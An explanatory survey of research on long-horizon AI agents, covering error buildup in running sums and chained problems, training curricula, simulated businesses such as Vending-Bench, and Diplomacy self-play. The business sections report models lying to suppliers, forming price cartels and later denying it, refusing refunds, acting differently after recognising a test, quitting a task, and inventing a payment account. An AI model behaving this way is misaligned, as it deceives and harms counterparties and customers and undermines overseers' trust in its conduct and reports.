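Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which length is the only difficulty. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is 40 and "stone" is −15, the correct answers are 40 and then 25. The model has all the facts it needs and doesn't have to plan. A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, so an earlier mistake doesn't make later turns wrong.

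The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate, this would mean about 95% accuracy per turn, but accuracy started near 100% and fell as the conversation went on. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

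To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the growing length of the text caused some of the drop. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this. But when the history contained mistakes, these models also made more mistakes, and their error rate rose with the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from pretraining, since the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

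Reasoning before answering removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to get the task right instead of continuing the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making the model work out each turn afresh. Asking models to check their earlier totals did not reliably fix the problem, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing them only the last few turns helped, but this works only on tasks that don't need information from further back.

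Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models failed at more than six. Reasoning let GPT-5 add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result amounts to about one error in 9,750 additions.

More realistic tasks also show signs of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agents and judged that about 48% of failures in simulated household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general assistant questions looked like self-conditioning. These estimates are loose, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it saw itself make it or because it still lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

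### Linking short problems into long ones

Adding numbers is a narrow skill, so two groups built long chains out of ordinary mathematics problems. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school-level word problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In its example, a babysitter paid $12 an hour earns $10 for 50 minutes of work. The second problem is to find how much more a girl needs to buy a wallet that costs ten times that amount, given her savings and some presents. She needs $5. The third is to find how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a letter to two friends twice a week, with the 5 from the previous answer as the number of pages in the letter. A program checks only the final answer, 1,040.

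Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, solved 82.8% of the single problems. It solved 35.1% of two-problem chains and 20.1% of three-problem chains, compared with the 68.5% and 56.7% expected if errors were independent. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a chain requires additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. In their model, the probability of getting link j right is pσⱼ, where p is the accuracy on single problems and σⱼ is the reliability of the additional skills at that link. The figures imply a σ of about 0.51 for the second link, so the model was about half as reliable on a problem that came second as on the same kind of problem alone.

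Part of the shortfall may arise simply because putting a new number into a problem can make its arithmetic harder. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links problems in a way that avoids this. Suppose the first answer is 12 and the second problem originally contained the number 30. The linked version replaces 30 with an unknown, defined as the first answer plus 18. A model that solves the first problem correctly therefore works on the second with its original numbers.

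Accuracy still fell a long way. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its chance of solving each problem were independent of the others, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Qwen3-235B fell from 92.3% to 29.2% on the same contest, compared with the 67% expected under independence. But on the previous year's contest it fell from 93.7% to 69.2%, close to the expected 72%. The independence assumption can therefore be nearly right for a model on one set of problems and badly wrong on another, even when the model's accuracy on single problems is almost the same.

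The errors in *R-HORIZON* also cast some doubt on the idea that models mainly lose track of intermediate results. Mistakes in passing an answer to the next problem were relatively rare. Most of the growth in errors came from mistakes inside the individual problems, and models often stopped after answering only some of them. Accuracy dropped sharply once the reasoning exceeded a certain length, and models used too much of their reasoning on some problems. These models were larger than the one in h1, so a small model may still fail mostly by losing track of intermediate results.

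### Training from short chains to long ones

Motwani and colleagues used their chains for reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer. They argue that such training should start with short chains. An attempt at a long chain normally earns the reward only if every link is right, so the share of rewarded attempts shrinks exponentially with length. If each link succeeds half the time, a ten-link chain succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. The signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate. To keep this ratio constant, a trainer who starts with full-length chains needs exponentially more attempts as the chains get longer.

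A curriculum trains the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on, adding a link only when the model has mastered the previous one. Most attempts then reach the new link, so the reward depends mainly on whether the model solves it. To reach a final success rate of c on chains of H links, the model can fail each link with a probability of about (−ln c)/H, which is 7% for a 50% success rate on ten links. The number of attempts needed per update then grows only in proportion to H, and the total amount of training grows polynomially. Rewarding every correct step would give the same scaling but would require a check for each step.

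The experiment trained Qwen-2.5-3B on chains of one to five problems, for 200 steps at each length. The table gives the percentage of chains solved for this method and for three alternatives that used the same amount of computing.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
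| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Short to long | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The order clearly mattered, since a random mix of the same range of lengths as the curriculum left the model worse at chains than no training. But the model never came near the mastery that the proof requires, and it still failed 41% of two-problem chains after the whole curriculum. The results support starting with short chains, but they don't test whether the amount of training needed grows polynomially. The proof also assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier links, and that practice on short chains can't improve the special skills needed for longer ones.

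Some of the improvement carried over to other problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of about one and a half problems out of 30, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while accuracy on geometry fell slightly. On chains of six to eight problems, the trained model also beat the original when each had 128 tries. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned something new and wasn't just using an old ability more often.

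In *R-HORIZON*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs of problems solved 34.1% of pairs from AIME 2024, against 16.7% for a model trained on single problems. It also scored higher on single problems, 65.4% against 57.9%. A model trained on chains of four problems solved 50.6% of chains of eight from easier contests, against 8.4% after single-problem training, so the benefit extended to chains twice as long as those used in training. *R-HORIZON* trained only on chains with a predicted success rate above 25%, which largely avoided the shortage of rewards described in the h1 argument.

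A trainer can also try to shorten the chain. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks that have identical decision rules and differ only in the number of actions, and studies macro-actions, which combine several actions into one. By the simple formula, a task of 64 actions, each 98% reliable, succeeds 27% of the time. If each macro-action combined four actions and was as reliable as a single action, the task would take 16 steps and succeed 72% of the time.

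### Imitating longer examples

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the shortage of rewards because each example shows the model what to do at every step, but a model trained on short examples may still fail on longer tasks. In October 2026, Nie, Lan and colleagues tested this in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* with tasks that turn one table into another through a series of operations such as sorting and filtering. At each step the agent sees the tables produced so far and chooses between two operations. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step tasks completed all 20 new four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. The same kind of model completed all 20 eight-step tasks when trained on eight-step examples, and 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks when trained on sixteen-step examples, so a model of this size could learn the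 longer tasks.

Longer tasks leave more tables on display, which greatly affected the four-step model's performance. When Nie and colleagues showed it only the contents of the tables needed for the next correct operation, it completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. This view also reveals which tables are relevant, but when the researchers named those tables and left the others visible, the model completed only 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks, compared with 19 when it had the same hint and the others were hidden. The amount of text doesn't seem to fully explain the difference either. In another test, eight irrelevant tables made the prompts over four times as long but lowered completions only from 8 to 7 of 20.

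Models trained with the restricted view became dependent on it. In each of three training runs on sixteen-step tasks, the model completed 50 of 50 tasks in the restricted view and 0 of 50 with all tables visible. Developers who restrict an agent's view during training may therefore get a model that fails without the restriction.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied the length of training examples for more realistic tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate records of a stronger model solving problems at a command line, and cut the records off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The four resulting models succeeded in 78, 97, 111 and 110 attempts on the same test tasks.

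Longer records include what the stronger model did after something went wrong, and models trained on them learned to recover from errors. One task was to modernise the build of an old Fortran program, where the build always fails at first. The model trained on the shortest records succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, and the model trained on the longest in 7 of 8. But models trained on the longest records also seem to have learned to carry on when it would be better to stop. On an easy task in the text editor Vim, the 8,000-token model succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while the 16,000-token model succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23. In a web-scraping task, the 16,000-token model often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while fixing it.

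The evidence for over-persistence is weaker than the evidence for recovery. Dang and colleagues say that a difference of one or two successes in eight is within the noise. The 12,000-token model also did worse than both on the Vim task, with one success in eight. Successful runs got longer on average, from 10.8 rounds with 12,000-token training to 12.7 with 16,000, but this could be partly because the model had begun to solve tasks that need more rounds.

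Training on shorter records before longer ones helped here too. A model trained first on 8,000-token records and then on 16,000-token ones succeeded in 123 attempts, against 110 for one trained on the longer records from the start. Dang and colleagues emphasise a refinement in which the second stage uses only the records to which the model already assigns the highest probability. The best version of this refinement reached 126, so most of the gain came without selecting records. The two-stage models also had more passes through the data, which may account for some of the gain.

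Some records are too long for a model to read at once. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take an agent more than 12 hours. They cut each record into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of every piece. The model's score on PaperBench, which tests this kind of work, rose from 38.6 to 55.9, and its average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733. The earlier model had not trained on these records, so the gain reflects the added records as well as the way of cutting them.

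Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a time limit that increased from stage to stage, which raised the score to 62.6. A judge model graded each attempt against a detailed list of criteria, so an attempt could receive partial credit even if it ran out of time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had produced the records, scored 69.8.

### Planning and carrying out the plan

The running sum gives the model its plan, and the linked problems list their steps in order, but in most real jobs the agent has to work out the steps itself. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, measured how much this matters on 600 simulated business tasks in fields such as sales and finance. They divided each turn of an agent's work into three decisions. In planning, the agent decides whether to look for tools, use one or finish. In selection, it chooses the tool, and in execution, it fills in the details of the request,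 such as the recipient of a message. Claude Opus 5.5 first made all three decisions, and then the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced it in one of them at a time.

The agent completed 33% of tasks when Opus handled planning, execution and selection. Its completion rate fell to 19% when Haiku replaced Opus in planning, 23% in execution and 26% in selection. (The paper's text gives 29% and 15% where its table has 33% and 19%, but the drop is 14 points either way.) Using the weaker model for planning lowered the rate most, but the agent attempted each task only once, so the four-point gap between planning and execution could be partly chance. Execution also has a narrower meaning here than it does for Sinha and colleagues, who use the word for carrying out a whole series of known steps. A weak planner can fail by losing track of the task over many turns, which might be an execution failure under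 their definition.

Instructions that described the usual workflows in each field and listed the relevant tools raised Opus to 55% and Haiku to 38%. Haiku with instructions beat Opus without them. Cao and Liu infer that much of the difficulty in planning comes from not knowing how a particular business does things. However, the tool lists came from the specifications of the test tasks and meant the agent didn't have to search for tools, so knowledge of workflows may explain only part of the improvement.

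### Recovery and unequal steps

The formula pⁿ counts any mistake as failure, but agents can often try again. Nie and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter model without special training on sixteen-step tasks. When they placed it in a correct intermediate state, it chose the right next operation 82% of the time over the last twelve steps. At that rate, it would get all twelve right only 9% of the time. Yet the model completed 16 of 20 tasks, because the software rejected wrong calls and let it continue. Every run included at least one rejected call, and the runs averaged 23 calls for 16 steps. Outside such a test, a wrong call may do something that trying again can't undo, such as deleting a file or charging a customer.

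Retries also make it hard to tell how long a task is from the record of an attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the required horizon, the number of operations the task needs, from the realised horizon, the number the agent performs. An agent that fails repeatedly can perform eighty operations on a task that needs twenty. The paper-reproducing agent's 733 turns, for example, could reflect persistence, wasted effort or both.

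A model can be more accurate on individual steps and still complete fewer tasks. In another experiment by Nie and colleagues, agents performed simulated school science tasks. A model trained on a mixture of short and long tasks agreed with the reference solution on 82% of steps and completed 27 of 90 attempts. A model trained on short tasks alone agreed on 70% of steps but completed 46 of 90. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so an agent can depart from it and succeed, or follow it closely and fail by getting a crucial step wrong.

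Synthetic chains usually give every step the same weight, while in real work a few steps may decide the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside its own workspace. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. If the other 97 actions were all correct, the agent would have been 99% accurate per step and still have messaged the wrong person.

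## Running a simulated business for a year

Unlike a chain of linked problems, a business doesn't give the agent its steps in order, even when each step is no harder than school arithmetic. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) therefore had language models run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business.

The simulated business is meant to test long-term coherence separately from task difficulty. METR had found that extra time helps language models much less than it helps people, but its research tasks were complex, and a model may fail such tasks simply because they are too hard. Ordering cola, filling a shelf and setting a price are easy even for a weak model. If a model does all three correctly for a month and then starts to fail, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

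### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by e-mail, giving quantities, a delivery address and an account number. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. The goods reach a storage room a few days later. A second agent, which takes instructions from the first, moves them into the machine's twelve slots, sets prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

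A formula simulates the customers' purchases. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the number of units that sell per day at that price, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales by about 30%, to seven cans. If each can costs $1 wholesale, the daily profit barely changes, from $10 to $9.80. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month and weather, cuts them by up to half if the machine offers too many products, and adds random noise.

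A run lasts 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it has to store anything older in notes. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold goods at their wholesale price.

Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and scores the model only on its final bank balance. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. Suppliers may now overcharge or change the terms after a deal. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. These changes make the test more realistic, but they weaken the original argument that a low score means the model lost track of what it was doing, because spotting a dishonest supplier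 is hard in itself.

### Early breakdowns

The first results were erratic. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. But every model had runs that collapsed, and in one of its five runs Sonnet sold nothing. One person, who played for five hours, finished with $844. That was less than o3-mini's average, but the person got through only 67 simulated days, making a profit of about $5 a day compared with roughly $4 a day in o3-mini's longer runs.

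Most collapses began with a small misunderstanding. An e-mail gave the date on which goods would arrive, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the delivery. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI, then refused to continue, writing that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at shorter and shorter notice, down to one second, over goods that had in fact arrived. In another run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of calling its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

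A full context window doesn't explain these failures. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its 30,000-token window filled, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its own filled. Across the models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. When Backlund and Petersson varied the window for GPT-4o mini, it did worse with a larger one. The collapses look more like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in running sums, since one alarmed message makes another more likely, but nobody tested this in the vending runs.

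### Scores in late 2026

The best models no longer break down in this way. Andon Labs reports that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The table gives average final balances for selected models, taken from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026).

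| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $8,314 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

Simulating a year of trading cost $810 in computing fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's fees exceeded the simulated business's starting capital.

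Commentators often compare these balances with about $63,000, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* attributes to Andon Labs as an estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. The same page then treats this estimate as "skilled-human performance" and concludes that the best models reach only a small fraction of it, though it is not a score that a person achieved. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the estimate, so higher scores are probably possible, but the comparison doesn't show whether people would do better.

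Newer models don't always earn more. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth, and evaluation awareness may be part of the reason. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that the model identified the simulation as a test and recalled from the published paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Identifying the test may have made it cautious, but its caution could have other causes.

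### Suppliers, rivals and lies

Vending-Bench 2 is also a social test, because even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can from the agent. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had failed to negotiate a lower price with its supplier. It then told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

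In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail and trade with each other, but each has its own score. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude had also steered competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so months later in simulated time.

Another game shows why such agreements break down. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes models that were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent makes 64 cents a bottle instead of 65, and may take most of their customers.

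Models differ widely in how often they collude. In each of its six Arena games, Claude Opus 5 either suggested a cartel or joined one. Opus 5.5 considered colluding roughly thirty times but never did, so its record is evidence about its tendencies rather than its capabilities. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since the rate of coordination in its e-mails was also more than twice as high.

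### Is profitable deception a skill?

There is a case for counting money the agent makes by lying. Under its instructions, only its bank balance matters. Lying successfully also takes some understanding of what the other side can check, and someone assessing a model's dangers would want to know that it can do this. People also bluff in games without being dishonest elsewhere. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports a reply from one of Andon Labs' founders that models may not reliably tell a simulation from reality, so their conduct in a game may carry over to real situations.

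However, lying is less risky in the simulation than in a real business. A real wholesaler might ask to see the competing quote, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can complain to their card company. Part of the profit from deception therefore comes from the simulation's lack of enforcement, and an agent that used the same methods in a real shop could lose money.

Deception also isn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which leads the table, never lied, according to Andon Labs. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds and earned about a third less. Among Claude models, better conduct has sometimes come with lower profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less collusion than in earlier models, no deception that the testers could find, and a lower score. Opus 5.5 also made less than Opus 5, but giving up cartels can't explain that drop, because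 these were solo runs with no rivals to collude with.

### Tests with fixed rules

In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object that a supplier played by a language model can reward promises no real business would accept. In their test, fixed rules with some random variation decide almost everything. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. A customer subscribes if the product's quality exceeds the minimum they accept at that price. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations, so a plan that works in the first months may fail later.

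Sixteen models each ran the business three times. Only three finished their best run with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, both around day 190. A short program with fixed prices and a few simple rules made $15.8 million. This comparison favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it in the simulator and kept the best one. The leaderboard has no human entry, so the results don't show how a person would do.

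Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested made a profit. They conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal. But product development and advertising cost money immediately and may pay off only weeks later, so even a good manager may not be able to make a profit in 50 days.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the agent still bargains with suppliers, but a program, rather than a language model, sets each supplier's price and decides whether to accept an offer. The language model only puts the decision into words, so the agent can't talk a supplier into selling below its hidden minimum. The agent runs up to four online stores over a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some of these inflate their prices, while others deliver too few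 goods or defective ones.

One supplier offers a product at ¥149.81. The supplier's hidden minimum is ¥101.27 and the market price is ¥199.75, so there is ¥98.48 to bargain over. An agent that accepts the first offer gets ¥49.94, or 51%, of this. Across all honest suppliers, the 18 models captured between 60% and 81% on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 captured the most. At 81%, it would pay about ¥120 for this product.

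Good bargaining didn't guarantee high profits. Opus 4.7 was also the best at avoiding fraud, with 0.12% of its spending going to fraudulent suppliers, but it finished the year with ¥259,000. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 18% of its spending to fraudulent suppliers and finished with ¥1.43 million. A benchmark that reported only the final balance wouldn't show how much GPT-5.6 Sol lost to fraud.

Repeat orders show that most agents learned little over the year. An agent that has bought a product for ¥110 has evidence that the supplier will sell at that price, and should use it as a starting point next time. Fan and colleagues compared the sequence of prices each agent paid with random orderings of the same prices. Sixteen of the 18 models did worse than random, often paying more for something they had already bought for less. The software deletes old messages to save space, and the agents made little use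 of their notes, so they may have lost the earlier prices. Most deals with fraudulent suppliers also involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with more than once.

CoffeeBench, by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), extends this kind of test to an economy of several different agents. In this respect it is closer to the Arena than to a test of a single shop.

### When a long run is not a long-horizon task

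Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *MerchantBench* that a long run doesn't meaningfully test long-term coherence if the products and the demand for them stay the same. An agent could find a good policy in the first week and repeat it for the rest of the year, so its steps would depend little on one another.

*StoreBench (2026)*, another simulated online store, gives some support for the point. Six of its seven models scored higher when they ran the store for a full year without scripted shocks than on its short tasks. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which in four of its nine attempts wrote that a background process was running the store, and then waited. The models also used different software and settings for the full year, so the length of the run isn't the only difference.

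Demand in MerchantBench follows real sales records for 98,843 products, so electric fans sell well in summer and hot water bags in winter. The agent can list at most 50 products at a time and holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop immediately buys the product from a supplier, but the customer's money arrives days later, and refunds or bad reviews may follow. The agent then has to connect a bad review with a choice it made earlier and decide whether to drop the product.

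Shi and colleagues ran each of eight models three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 48 runs. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max in the more elaborate scaffold, finished with an average of RMB 59,460. This was 27.3% of the RMB 217,610 averaged by three people with no experience of online selling. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple program that removed unsold products and replaced them using the daily market report.

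The people earned less per order than the best model, about RMB 23 compared with about RMB 29, but had nearly five times as many orders from about the same number of listings. They kept replacing products as the seasons changed, and by December and January the average product in their shops was in greater demand than 80% of the catalogue. Three people are a small sample, and they worked through a visual dashboard over five days, but the gap is large and their lead can't be due to prior expertise.

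Some agents gradually stopped looking after the shop, which Shi and colleagues call a loss of operational coherence. In the simpler scaffold, the share of twelve-hour turns in which Qwen3.7-Max acted fell from 68% to 23%. The human participants stayed active all year.

Other agents lost strategic coherence, either because their actions no longer served the goal or because they failed to revise a bad policy. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop couldn't recover, and did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and its shop shrank from 47 products to three over nine months. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, acted in almost every turn in the simpler scaffold but still finished with less than a fifth of the human average.

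The tests compare as follows.

| Test | Length | Suppliers and customers | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | 2,000 messages | Language model suppliers, formula for customers | One person, five hours |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 365 days | As above, with dishonest suppliers and refund demands | Estimate of good play |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Mostly fixed rules | None on the leaderboard |
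| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | Fixed rules, worded by a language model | None on the leaderboard |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | Real demand data, no bargaining | Three novices |

Researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, helped build both E-Commerce Bench and MerchantBench. A Qwen model had the best result on MerchantBench and was the best learner on E-Commerce Bench, so it would be useful for outside researchers to repeat the tests.

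### Real shops

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the vending business with real customers in Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

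Some of the mistakes resembled those in the simulation. The agent told customers to pay into an account that it had made up, and once promised to deliver goods in person while wearing a blazer. But the most revealing failures came from conversations with customers, who in Vending-Bench could only buy or not buy. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, the agent stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Others persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees and so qualified for its employee discount, it announced that it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree.

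Later Claude models had almost the opposite problem, lying to simulated suppliers and refusing refunds. A good score against suppliers is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will treat customers who ask for favours. The contrast doesn't show that real customers make an agent more generous, because the models and their instructions had also changed.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company drew on them when it added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2. In December 2026 it published the first results of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up and run their own businesses with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15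 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, after spending only $65 per business on advertising. Most new businesses would probably lose money in their first three days, and an agent can win over so short a period by doing almost nothing.

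## Diplomacy agents trained on self-play and on human games

In most of the business simulations, the agent's suppliers and rivals were programs or other language models, so a high balance didn't show how well the agent would deal with people. A series of experiments with the board game Diplomacy tested this more directly. Researchers trained some agents against copies of themselves and used human games to help train others, then had both kinds play with people. The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used systems built only for Diplomacy.

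### How Diplomacy works

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 centres. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Equally strong units block each other, so players usually need someone else's support to advance. Promises of support are not binding, and only one player can win.

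If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives player i the share

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

where C is the number of centres a player holds. A player with 10 centres whose surviving rivals hold 8, 6, 5 and 5 scores 100/250, or 40%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%. Many experiments use "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

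### Why self-play can fail with strangers

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Self-play can find an equilibrium in such a game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the game is balanced, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to contrast this with cooperation. In the competitive tree, a program assumes the human will reply well and chooses a move worth 3 points, then gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, the program assumes its partner will help it earn 8 points, but gets 1 when the partner chooses differently.

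Games with cooperation can also have many incompatible equilibria. Suppose France and Germany can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports. An agent might learn in one training run that France always attacks, and in another that Germany does. Copies from the same run play well together. But if France is played by a copy from the second run and Germany by a copy from the first, both support an attack that nobody makes. More computing power won't fix this, because neither convention is better than the other.

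### DORA and the private conventions of its copies

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. One neural network estimates how good a position is for each player, and another proposes promising orders. On every turn, a search computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and both networks learn to match its results. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so the search also tries small changes to good combinations.

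In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested agents by playing one against six copies of another. One opponent was SearchBot, an earlier agent that combines search with networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play.

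| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

Both versions of DORA seem to have learned a way of playing that works only with copies of themselves. They were trained by the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each scored far below 14.3% when it was alone among copies of the other. This makes it unlikely that DORA scored low against SearchBot simply because it was weak at the seven-player game.

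### The same effect in a shared kitchen

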